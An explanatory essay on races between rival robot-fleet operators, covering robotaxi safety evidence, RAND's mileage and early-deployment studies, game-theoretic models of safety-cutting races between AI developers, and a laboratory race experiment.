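# Competition between operators of rival robot fleets

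## What rival fleet operators compete for, and why safety takes time

A fleet operator is an organisation, such as a company or an armed force, that decides where, when and with what software a group of autonomous machines runs. The machines may be robotaxis, delivery drones, satellites, legged robots or military drones. Most operators have rivals. In the United States, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, competes with Amazon's Zoox and with Tesla. In China, Baidu has a robotaxi fleet. Robotaxis are the easiest fleets to study because they work on public streets and US regulators require their developers to report crashes.

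Rival fleet operators compete for territory, riders, road data, engineers and contracts. A robotaxi's software can handle only certain roads, areas and weather, and some regulators also require a permit to test or run driverless vehicles (vehicles with no person aboard who is responsible for taking over). The regulator can restrict or suspend that permit. Engineers take what they know with them when they change employer. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article on how the industry works and how to govern it, reports that riders in Atlanta and Austin can hail a Waymo car only through the Uber app. A rival fleet that wants Uber's customers there needs its own deal with Uber. Makers of military drones compete to sell to defence ministries.

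Some competition between fleet operators is ordinary, in that the better or cheaper service wins whenever it arrives. Competition becomes a race when arriving before a rival is itself valuable. The leader is the operator ahead in a race, and a follower is one trying to catch up. Races matter for safety because of the safety cost, which is the time, money or capability that an operator gives up to make its machines safer. An extra month of testing costs an operator roughly a month of revenue in ordinary competition, and in a race the operator may also lose the lead.

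### What an early start is worth

*Regulating Robotaxis* assumes, as a slight simplification, that every car in a company's fleet has the same sensors, computers and software, and so the same driver. When one car handles a situation badly, engineers can change the software, test the change in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads, and then update every other car. An operator with more cars on the road encounters more unusual situations and can, at least in principle, fix its software to handle them sooner.

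Larger fleets also have an advantage because each of the major robotaxi companies has spent billions on development, and that cost is much the same for a hundred cars as for ten thousand. Cars in a busy network also drive less without passengers, because the next rider is likely to be close by. Even in dense San Francisco, Waymo's cars run empty more than 40% of the time. Riders may stick with the app they know, and early popularity can shape the law as well. Uber established itself before many cities could enforce their existing rules or write new ones, and according to the article, robotaxis are likely to become similarly hard to regulate once many people depend on them.

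It is less clear how much these advantages are worth. An operator has to pay for maps, depots and remote assistance again in every city, so a lead in Phoenix is of limited help in Boston. Data help only if the operator keeps them and finds the rare events in them, and a change that fixes one error can introduce another. Riders can also use a rival's app or take the bus. Cheap hardware may matter more than an early launch. Waymo's co-chief executive has said that the equipment on its cars can cost as much as $100,000, while Baidu claims to build a whole robotaxi, including the driving system, for under $30,000. *Regulating Robotaxis* still predicts that a few companies will dominate, based on costs and the history of Uber and Lyft, which split the market in most US cities. Since both companies have survived, their history doesn't clearly show how much being first is worth.

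### Two fleets in one city

Competition between fleets need not harm anyone. Turan and Alizadeh (2020), in *Competition in Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems*, compared a modelled city with one profit-seeking operator of electric robotaxis to the same city with two.

The city in the model is a set of places, with a known number of people who want to travel between each pair. Each operator sets a fare for every pair, carries the riders who accept, moves empty cars to where the next riders are, and decides where to charge. It pays for electricity and for every period that a car spends driving or charging. Both operators have the same costs.

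Riders differ in how much they value the trip itself, x, and in how much they like the first company, y. Both values are spread evenly between zero and L, the most that anyone would pay. A ride with the first company is worth σx + (1 − σ)y to the rider, and a ride with the second is worth σx + (1 − σ)(L − y). The higher σ is, the more riders care about the trip relative to the brand. If L is $50 and σ is 0.6, a rider with x = $30 and y = $40 values the first company's ride at $34 and the second's at $22. If both charge $20, she takes the first and is $14 better off. If the first company then raises its fare to $33, she switches, because she would gain $1 by staying and $2 by switching, but she would have paid the $33 if the first company had been a monopoly.

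Turan and Alizadeh prove that if trips are cheap enough to provide and riders are not too loyal, two such companies settle on the same fares, which are never higher than the monopolist's. They then ran the model on Manhattan taxi trips from one Thursday afternoon in May 2019. With σ at 0.6, a second company cut average fares by 20% and increased rides by 44%. Consumer surplus, the gap between what riders would have paid and what they did pay, doubled. Each company earned 43% less than the monopolist. The table gives the two-company outcome as a multiple of the monopoly outcome for three values of σ.

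| σ | Average fare | Total rides | Profit of each company | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.57 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 1.73 | 0.32 | 2.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 2.04 | 0 | 4.18 |

Part of the gain comes from choice and would exist even if fares did not change. In the model, at a fare of $20 and σ of 0.6, a single company carries two-thirds of the people who want a ride, while two companies together carry five-sixths, because some people who would not ride with the first will ride with the second. The rest comes from price, and that part grows as brand loyalty weakens.

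This model has no crashes and, unlike models of racing, doesn't let companies trade safety for speed. Neither company can spend money on safety, skimp on it or launch early, and neither has development costs to recover. The model therefore supports only a limited conclusion, that rivalry between fleets is good for riders unless some further mechanism makes it dangerous. Lower profit could be one such mechanism, since a company that earns 43% less, as in the profit column, has less to spend on testing. Rivalry could also improve safety. *Regulating Robotaxis* argues that if several companies develop driving systems independently, engineers could eventually combine them, so that one system backs up another.

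### Why proof of safety is slow

Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that a robotaxi's safety depends on how it behaves in mixed traffic, among human drivers and pedestrians, so nobody can determine it from the design alone. The obvious test is to drive the vehicles and count what goes wrong, but this is difficult because road deaths are very rare per mile driven.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the US research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles it would take. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Call R the chance of getting through one mile without a death; at the human rate R is 0.9999999891. The chance of n such miles in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. An operator that wants to claim, with confidence C, that its fleet is no deadlier than human drivers needs a clean run so long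 that a fleet at exactly the human rate would manage it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), about −3.0, and the denominator is about −0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

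This requirement is lenient because it assumes a perfect record. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for an imperfect fleet, a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Smaller differences from human drivers take more miles to detect. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes 11 billion miles if the fleet is 20% safer, and 215 billion if it is only 5% safer.

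Less serious harms are more common, so operators need fewer miles to measure them. Police reports for 2013 record 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles. At those rates, an operator could show a 20% improvement in reported crashes after 65 million miles and in injuries after 161 million. It can therefore know a fair amount about ordinary crashes while still knowing little about deaths. Waymo, with about 200 million miles by February 2026, is in that position. Outsiders cannot make this calculation for most of its rivals, which publish few or no mileage figures, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

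Driverless Future, a website on automated driving, criticizes the RAND calculation for counting deaths instead of fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. The criticism is fair, but the correction slightly increases the required distance, to around 290 million miles. A better objection comes from a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, who finds it unrealistic to assume that nobody knows anything about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before the first drive, and the useful question is how much the miles add to the confidence they already had.

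That seems right, and it means that 275 million miles is not a fixed threshold. But the same contributor defends simple checks of this kind, because people still claim great safety on very little evidence, and because such checks show what would follow in the best case, where nothing changes while the miles build up. A great deal changes in a working fleet. Operators update the software, and Kalra and Paddock note that verifying a change in performance can itself take many millions of miles. An operator that updates quickly to keep pace with a rival may therefore weaken its own evidence, since some of its miles were driven by software it no longer uses.

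The human benchmark also changes over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Goodall (2021) notes in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that national crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a machine that only matches the average drives worse than a sober, attentive person.

### The case for early deployment

Waiting for proof can also lead to more deaths, if the machines are in fact safer drivers than people. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), which Kalra wrote with David Groves, compares a rule that admits automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with rules that require 75% or 90%. Waiting did not reduce long-run deaths in any of the conditions Kalra and Groves explored. At best the totals were about equal, and at worst the delay led to more than half a million additional deaths.

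RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures RAND modeled. In the first, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles driven in the US after 40 years, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on near perfection, so the cars arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 the cars have saved 580,000 lives.

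The comparison depends heavily on three assumptions. The first is that cars improve by driving, so a larger fleet gets safer sooner. The second is that a stricter standard causes a delay of two decades; a two-year delay would do far less harm. The third is that the public will tolerate the early crashes, which Kalra herself doubted. She thought that a backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.

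The argument depends on separating the risk a machine poses per mile from the total harm over time, which is that risk multiplied by the miles driven and added up over the years. At the 2013 rate, a hundred round-the-clock test cars that were twice as deadly as human drivers would kill about one person every two years. Cars 10% safer than human drivers, covering 80% of the 3 trillion miles Americans drive annually, would still be involved in about 23,500 deaths a year, while preventing about 2,600. RAND argues that a small early risk is worth taking if it brings forward a large later reduction in harm. Philip Koopman (2025), who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, argued in the same mailing-list discussion that, besides total harm, people care about where the risk falls, for instance when it moves from one group to another, and about whether a machine drives negligently.

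Taken together, the two RAND studies raise a harder problem, because the evidence that would justify a mass launch would arrive only after it. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming from deaths alone that a fleet is 10% safer than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles, or some 2,300 years for the hundred test cars. Only mass deployment could supply that many miles. RAND concedes that no accepted method exists for telling when a particular car has reached a given level of safety. An earlier RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), also warned that a better-than-average standard might lead makers to build cars no safer than the standard requires. The case for early deployment applies to machines that are already safer than human drivers, and an operator that fears losing a city to a rival has a motive to decide, on thin evidence, that its own machines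 are.

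## Models of a race in which safety costs time

An operator in a race has a reason to cut its testing short, but how much it gains depends on how its rival responds. Economists and game theorists have modeled this interaction for companies developing advanced AI, or for technology races in general, but none of their models includes vehicles or streets. The models are still useful for thinking about fleets because each is built on exact assumptions about what the rivals know, what they want and who suffers when something goes wrong. Some of their conclusions reverse when those assumptions change.

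### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so any increase in safety reduces a team's progress by the same amount. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

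A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They consider three conditions. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

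The public case is the easiest to work through. Suppose that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a gap, Δ, and that the leader chooses safety s. The follower can let the leader win, in which case the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e. Staying behind is therefore worth s(1 − e). Or the follower can overtake. Since it is less capable by Δ, it has to go below the leader's safety by slightly more than Δ, and it then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ. The follower stays behind as long as

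s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader sets its safety at the gap divided by the enmity, capped at 1. It would lose the race if it chose more safety than that, and choosing less would add risk without any benefit.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the gap is only 0.1, the leader still wins, but its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

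To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
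| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when information is private and μ is large. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they have no information. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, even a very capable leader takes risks if the second team is close behind.

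Armstrong and colleagues think AI developers are close to the no-information case, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A company with hundreds of cars on the road seems further from that case. It knows a good deal about its own capability and something about its rivals', so the last two columns are the ones relevant to fleets. Experiments, such as a laboratory race between two companies, can test whether people cut safety the way these equilibria predict.

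### What theft does to the leader

*Racing to the Precipice* doesn't discuss theft, but its formula implies that theft can make the race more dangerous even if the thief is careful and doesn't win. If the follower steals a design that raises its capability by 0.1, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader responds by halving its safety, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

This result depends on several assumptions. The stolen secret has to raise capability. A better way of testing or braking would instead make the thief safer without slowing it down, which the model does not cover. The theft also has to narrow the gap between the top two teams. If the third team steals just enough to catch up with the second, that gap stays the same. If the follower's capability rises by 0.5, it becomes the new leader with a gap of 0.3, and its safety is 0.6, higher than the old leader's.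 In a two-team race, then, theft raises the danger only if it adds less than twice the original gap to the follower's capability.

The leader also has to know about the theft. If it doesn't, it still believes the gap is 0.2 and keeps its safety level at 0.4. The follower can now overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.2 it would get by staying behind, so it wins the race with about a 70% chance of disaster. In this example, an undetected theft is slightly less dangerous than a known one, but the leader loses the race.

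Finally, enmity has to stay the same. The enmity in the derivation is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to overtake. A theft may embitter the leader who is its victim, but this increases the danger further only if the follower comes to share the leader's anger.

The same reasoning applies to voluntary sharing, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce enmity. Sharing a technology can also narrow the gap. If the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1, enmity has to fall from 0.5 to below 0.25 before the leader becomes safer than it was.

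### When regulation helps and when it slows useful work

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when someone should enforce safety, which nobody does in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their race has many rounds. A safe team pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team skips the cost and moves at a higher speed v. Each round brings some income, and the team that finishes first takes a large prize, which teams share if they tie. An unsafe team has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. It may also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

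In this evolutionary model, 100 simulated teams play the race in pairs. Some are always safe, some never are, and others start safe and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more instead of working out an equilibrium.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the income along the way, and the result depends on only v and p. Han and colleagues average payoffs over the length of the race, so a team that wins the same prize sooner does better. Measure everything in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe team needs. Two safe teams share the prize and get 1/2 each. Two unsafe teams get it v times sooner but may lose it, so each expects (1 − p)v/2. Safety is better for both when 1/2 is the larger amount, which means

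p > 1 − 1/v.

That doesn't mean that teams will choose safety. An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and expects (1 − p)v, leaving the safe team with almost nothing. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet either kind. Adding up the two possible matches, a safe team gets 1/2 and an unsafe one gets 3(1 − p)v/2. Safety is the more likely of the two strategies to spread only if

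p > 1 − 1/(3v).

When unsafe teams are 50% faster, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The table shows one case below both, one between them and one above both.

| Chance of a setback | Both safe, each gets | Both unsafe, each gets | Unsafe team against a safe one gets | A rule requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | slows useful work |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | helps |
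| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 | changes little |

Regulation helps in the middle row. Both teams would be better off if both were safe, but each can gain by being careless while the other is safe, so both are careless and end up with 0.30. At a risk of 0.9, teams learn to be careful without a rule. At 0.2, a rule would make both teams worse off because it delays a prize they would probably have won anyway. Adding teams widens the range of risks in which regulation helps, since a larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless team, which then wins.

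In a long race, by contrast, the prize is so far off that teams care mostly about their income in each round, which they can lose if they are caught neglecting safety. Safe teams therefore do well. If setbacks are unlikely, though, teams can be more cautious than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would then raise welfare. In an article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded that a single rule for every race would work badly and that the races due to end soonest most need regulating. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the model to networks of unequal competitors, where the behaviour that is best for the group also depends on how long the race lasts.

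I would be careful with the case for less regulation, because welfare in this model is the average payoff of the racers.

 

The model includes only losses to participants in the race, even when a setback hits several teams at once. It leaves out harm to bystanders, such as a pedestrian injured by a careless robotaxi. Including that harm would raise the level of safety that is best overall, and a safety rule would then help in some races where it otherwise only slows useful work.

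### Two firms that could slow down together

Rivals might also restrain themselves without a regulator. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would do so. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to pace their progress so that safety research could keep up.

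Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, is possible only when the more capable firm exceeds the level that safety knowledge supports. The chance of disaster per unit of time is called the hazard. A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does, with α larger than β.

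If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves at the speed of safety, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but the firms face no hazard. With future profits discounted at a rate r and a constant hazard λ, each unit of current profit is worth

- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both firms pace, and
- 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that the firms get by racing together. Below that threshold, two level firms cannot keep pacing permanently in any equilibrium that depends only on their current positions. Above a second threshold, (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two thresholds, permanent pacing and constant racing are both possible.

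One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples falls in this middle range. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the two levels are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9. For two firms that start even, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345. If a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival never does, the firm gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone, because each has to expect the other to slow down too.

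The threat of a race can create that expectation. Both firms pace, but if either speeds up, both race from then on. This threat works whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together, provided the hazard isn't so high that the threat stops being credible.

The threat works less well if a firm can hide what it is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that breaks the arrangement can therefore race unseen and build a lead of (1 − g)L before the other responds. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula makes cheating worthwhile once the lag exceeds about 0.61 units of time. The units are arbitrary and don't correspond to months or years, but the result shows that the same two firms can sustain restraint with a short lag and not with a long one. Pacing can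 survive a lag of any length only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased systems would shorten the lag.

This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about rivals is often dangerous. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their level of safety once, so they can use information only to judge how much they can get away with or how much they must risk. Firms that keep watching each other can also use it to punish cheating. The better model for a pair of fleet operators depends on whether they can respond to each other before the race ends.

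### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A company may race because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it doesn't bear all the harm its speed causes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons with a model in which three AI laboratories choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each keeps its own business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier makes a laboratory more likely, but not certain, to win the prize.

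Gan measures the incentive to race with a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under a rule that sets the same pace for everyone, the hurdle is 0.25% a month, which reflects only the loss from receiving profits later. A racing laboratory loses another 2.5% by falling behind in the contest, for a total of 2.75% per month of delay. But it bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the reduction in total hazard must be three times as large, about 8.3%. Gan attributes 0.25 points of this to discounting, 0.5 to the harm that falls on the other laboratories, and 7.5 to the contest.

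The next table shows the model's results when one or both of the reasons to race are absent. The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability | Time to finish, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race in which each laboratory bears all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
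| No contest for the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the calculation first removes the contest or first makes laboratories bear all the hazard they add. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If the laboratories already bear all the hazard they add, removing the contest cuts the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that bears a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed as one that bears all of it.

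These figures are illustrations and shouldn't count as evidence that competition causes most of the danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability and chooses the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5 points are what remains after the other two reasons, so the contest's large contribution partly follows from these assumptions. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

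In the model, if one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only part of the way, from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the rule would bring. Requiring more safety work also reduces the risk less than one might expect, because all three laboratories respond by racing faster. When each must use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common pace, the same requirement would lower it to 4%.

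Gan also finds that laboratories would slow down to the common pace if they all published every finding immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so there would be nothing to race for. Theft also reduces the leader's advantage, but it has the opposite effect on pace because it brings the follower closer and leaves the prize in place. Delayed publication falls between the two, because the publisher keeps its head start until the release.

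### When rivals compete on safety

In all of these models a team gets ahead by being less safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which the opposite can happen. One company provides an AI model that several competing firms use in their products. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can spend money on training that makes such accidents rarer.

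A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more. Some of those sales come from its rivals. They are worth nothing to the industry as a whole, but they are worth a lot to the firm, which therefore spends more on safety than the firms would choose if they maximized their joint profit. In Tsoy's equations the gain from a safer product is larger for a competing firm than for the industry by a factor of

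(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With two firms and γ at 0.8, the factor is 1.67. If doubling the effort on safety halves the accidents, the level of safety rises with the square root of this factor, so competing firms end up with about 29% more safety than they would choose together.

However, more competitors can lead each firm to choose less safety. Adding a third firm to this example lowers each firm's chosen level by about 8%, because each firm sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs per sale. The provider may also spend too little, because its work makes every firm's product safer but it collects only part of the benefit in fees. A robotaxi company that buys its driving system from a supplier could face the same problem.

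The contest in Gan's model also rewards a company for taking business from its rivals. There, speed wins the business, while in Tsoy's model it is a lower accident bill. Competition raises spending on safety in Tsoy's market because of four assumptions:

- The firm that sells the product pays for its accidents.
- The accidents are small and frequent enough that more training data predictably reduces them. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes.
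- No firm can use the technology to drive the others out of the market, so arriving first brings no lasting prize.
- Safety costs money but doesn't delay the launch.

The result depends mostly on the last two assumptions. If a firm could win the market for good by launching a year early, a lower accident bill later might not make up for the lost year. If victims or taxpayers paid for the accidents, a firm would gain little by preventing them, even without a race.

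### What changes for a fleet

A civil fleet differs from the AI projects in the racing models because its accidents are usually local, visible and insurable. A robotaxi crash harms the people at the scene and costs the operator money, but it doesn't destroy the operator's rivals, which may even gain customers from it.

A small change to *Racing to the Precipice* shows why this matters. Suppose that the leader's failure leaves the follower with a payoff of f instead of zero, because the follower is still in business and the market is open again. Staying behind is now worth s(1 − e) + (1 − s)f, while overtaking is still worth s − Δ. Comparing the two as before, the leader's safety becomes

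s = (Δ + f) / (e + f),

again capped at 1. With the original gap of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and f at 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The follower has less reason to overtake because it can wait for the leader to fail, and this lets the leader be more careful. Theft also does less damage. Halving the gap now lowers the leader's safety by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

The improvement disappears if one operator's crash turns the public or the regulator against the whole industry. Then f is close to zero, and the original formula applies again. A shared backlash gives operators a common interest in restraint, as the shared disaster does for Fudenberg and Koh's two firms, but they would need to see each other's progress to act on it. Operators can see a rival's cars on the street, but usually not the software it plans to release next month.

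Visibility also makes careless operators more likely to be caught. In Han and colleagues' model, this discourages carelessness mainly in long races. A regulator that suspends an operating permit takes away income for more than one round, which the model treats as equivalent to better detection. In a short race for a single city, a penalty may come too late if the winner has already signed up most of the riders.

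Insurance moves a fleet closer to Tsoy's market if the premium depends on the operator's own record, because an operator with fewer crashes then pays less per mile and can charge lower fares. A flat premium would weaken that incentive, since careful operators would subsidize careless ones. Even a well-designed premium works best for ordinary crashes, which produce enough claims to price within months. An insurer must wait as long as the operator does for enough data on deaths. Market pressure could therefore push rivals to prevent dents and minor injuries but do little to reduce the risk of a fatal crash.

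This helps armed forces much less. They have no customers to lose to a rival, so they don't insure their drones against that, and they may hide both their capabilities and their accidents. Their enmity can also exceed 1, meaning they would rather suffer a disaster than let the other side win. Armstrong and colleagues exclude this case from their model.

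## A laboratory race between two companies

The racing models show what competitors would do if they calculated correctly or copied whoever was earning most. To test what people actually do, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the many-round race from *To regulate or not* into an online game for two players. They published the experiment in July 2026.

Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, 340 finished. Each person represented a company racing an anonymous rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, the player chose between two options, labeled Safe and Unsafe.

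### The rules and one short race

A Safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Both companies choose at the same time, then see each other's choice, who is ahead and how much risk each has built up. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 0.2 chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds.

In each round, the companies earn 1 unit each if both are Safe and 2 each if both are Unsafe. If only one is Unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. The company with the most steps at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. If they tie, each gets 50.

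At the end of the race, the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the companies tie, both face this risk, but a loser faces none, however often it chose Unsafe.

Here is a race that ends after five rounds.

| Round | Company A | Company B | Steps so far (A, B) | Units so far (A, B) |
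|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5, 1 | 2.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6, 6.5 | 6.6, 8.4 |

B wins by half a step. The maximum chance of a setback is 60%, and B chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so its chance is 36%. On average it earns 64% of 108.4 units, or 69.4, while A keeps its 6.6. If both had chosen Safe in the last round, they would have tied and averaged 43.3 each, compared with 37.1 if both had chosen Unsafe. Both companies do better if both choose Safe than if both choose Unsafe, but each does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the other does. Real players also had to consider that they didn't know which round would be the last.

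### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting any data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But from the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group, a difference well within chance (p = 0.84).

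They also expected people's general attitude to risk to affect how they played. Before the race, everyone picked one of six coin flips, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict how often people played Unsafe (p = 0.15).

The experimenters added the group with a maximum of 10% after seeing that people behaved differently from the original model. These players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups is just significant (p = 0.049 in both cases, after correcting for three comparisons). I would put little weight on this difference. It is no longer significant in regressions that account for paired players influencing each other. The new group also played later than the others and came from a different mix of countries, with South Africans making up 69% of its members, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

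### Following a rival, and falling behind

The findings the experimenters emphasize come from exploratory analysis, which they had not preregistered. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a choice change with circumstances, on 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. They left out the first round because people had no previous round to respond to.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the simplest model that includes it, the coefficient is 0.863, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 2.4. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so 70% of the time after the rival chose it. The effect of being ahead is much less stable, as shown in the next table, where positive numbers mean more Unsafe play.

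| Version of the regression | Rival was Unsafe last round | Being one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Simple, plus the player's first choice | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| With interactions | 0.640 (p < 0.01) | −0.238 (not significant) |
| With interactions, plus the player's first choice | 0.607 (p < 0.01) | −0.296 (p < 0.05) |
| With interactions and a separate baseline for each pair | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

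The experimenters conclude that being ahead makes people more careful and falling behind makes them take risks. Only one of the five versions supports this at the usual 5% threshold, and in the two simple ones the effect has the opposite sign.

Even the significant figure, −0.296, applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round, because interactions let the effect of a lead depend on what both players had just done. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect in the other cases. It is close to zero (−0.08) if only the rival chose Unsafe, and about 0.2 if the player chose Unsafe, whatever the rival did. These estimates suggest that a player who has just taken a risk is slightly more likely to take another when in the lead.

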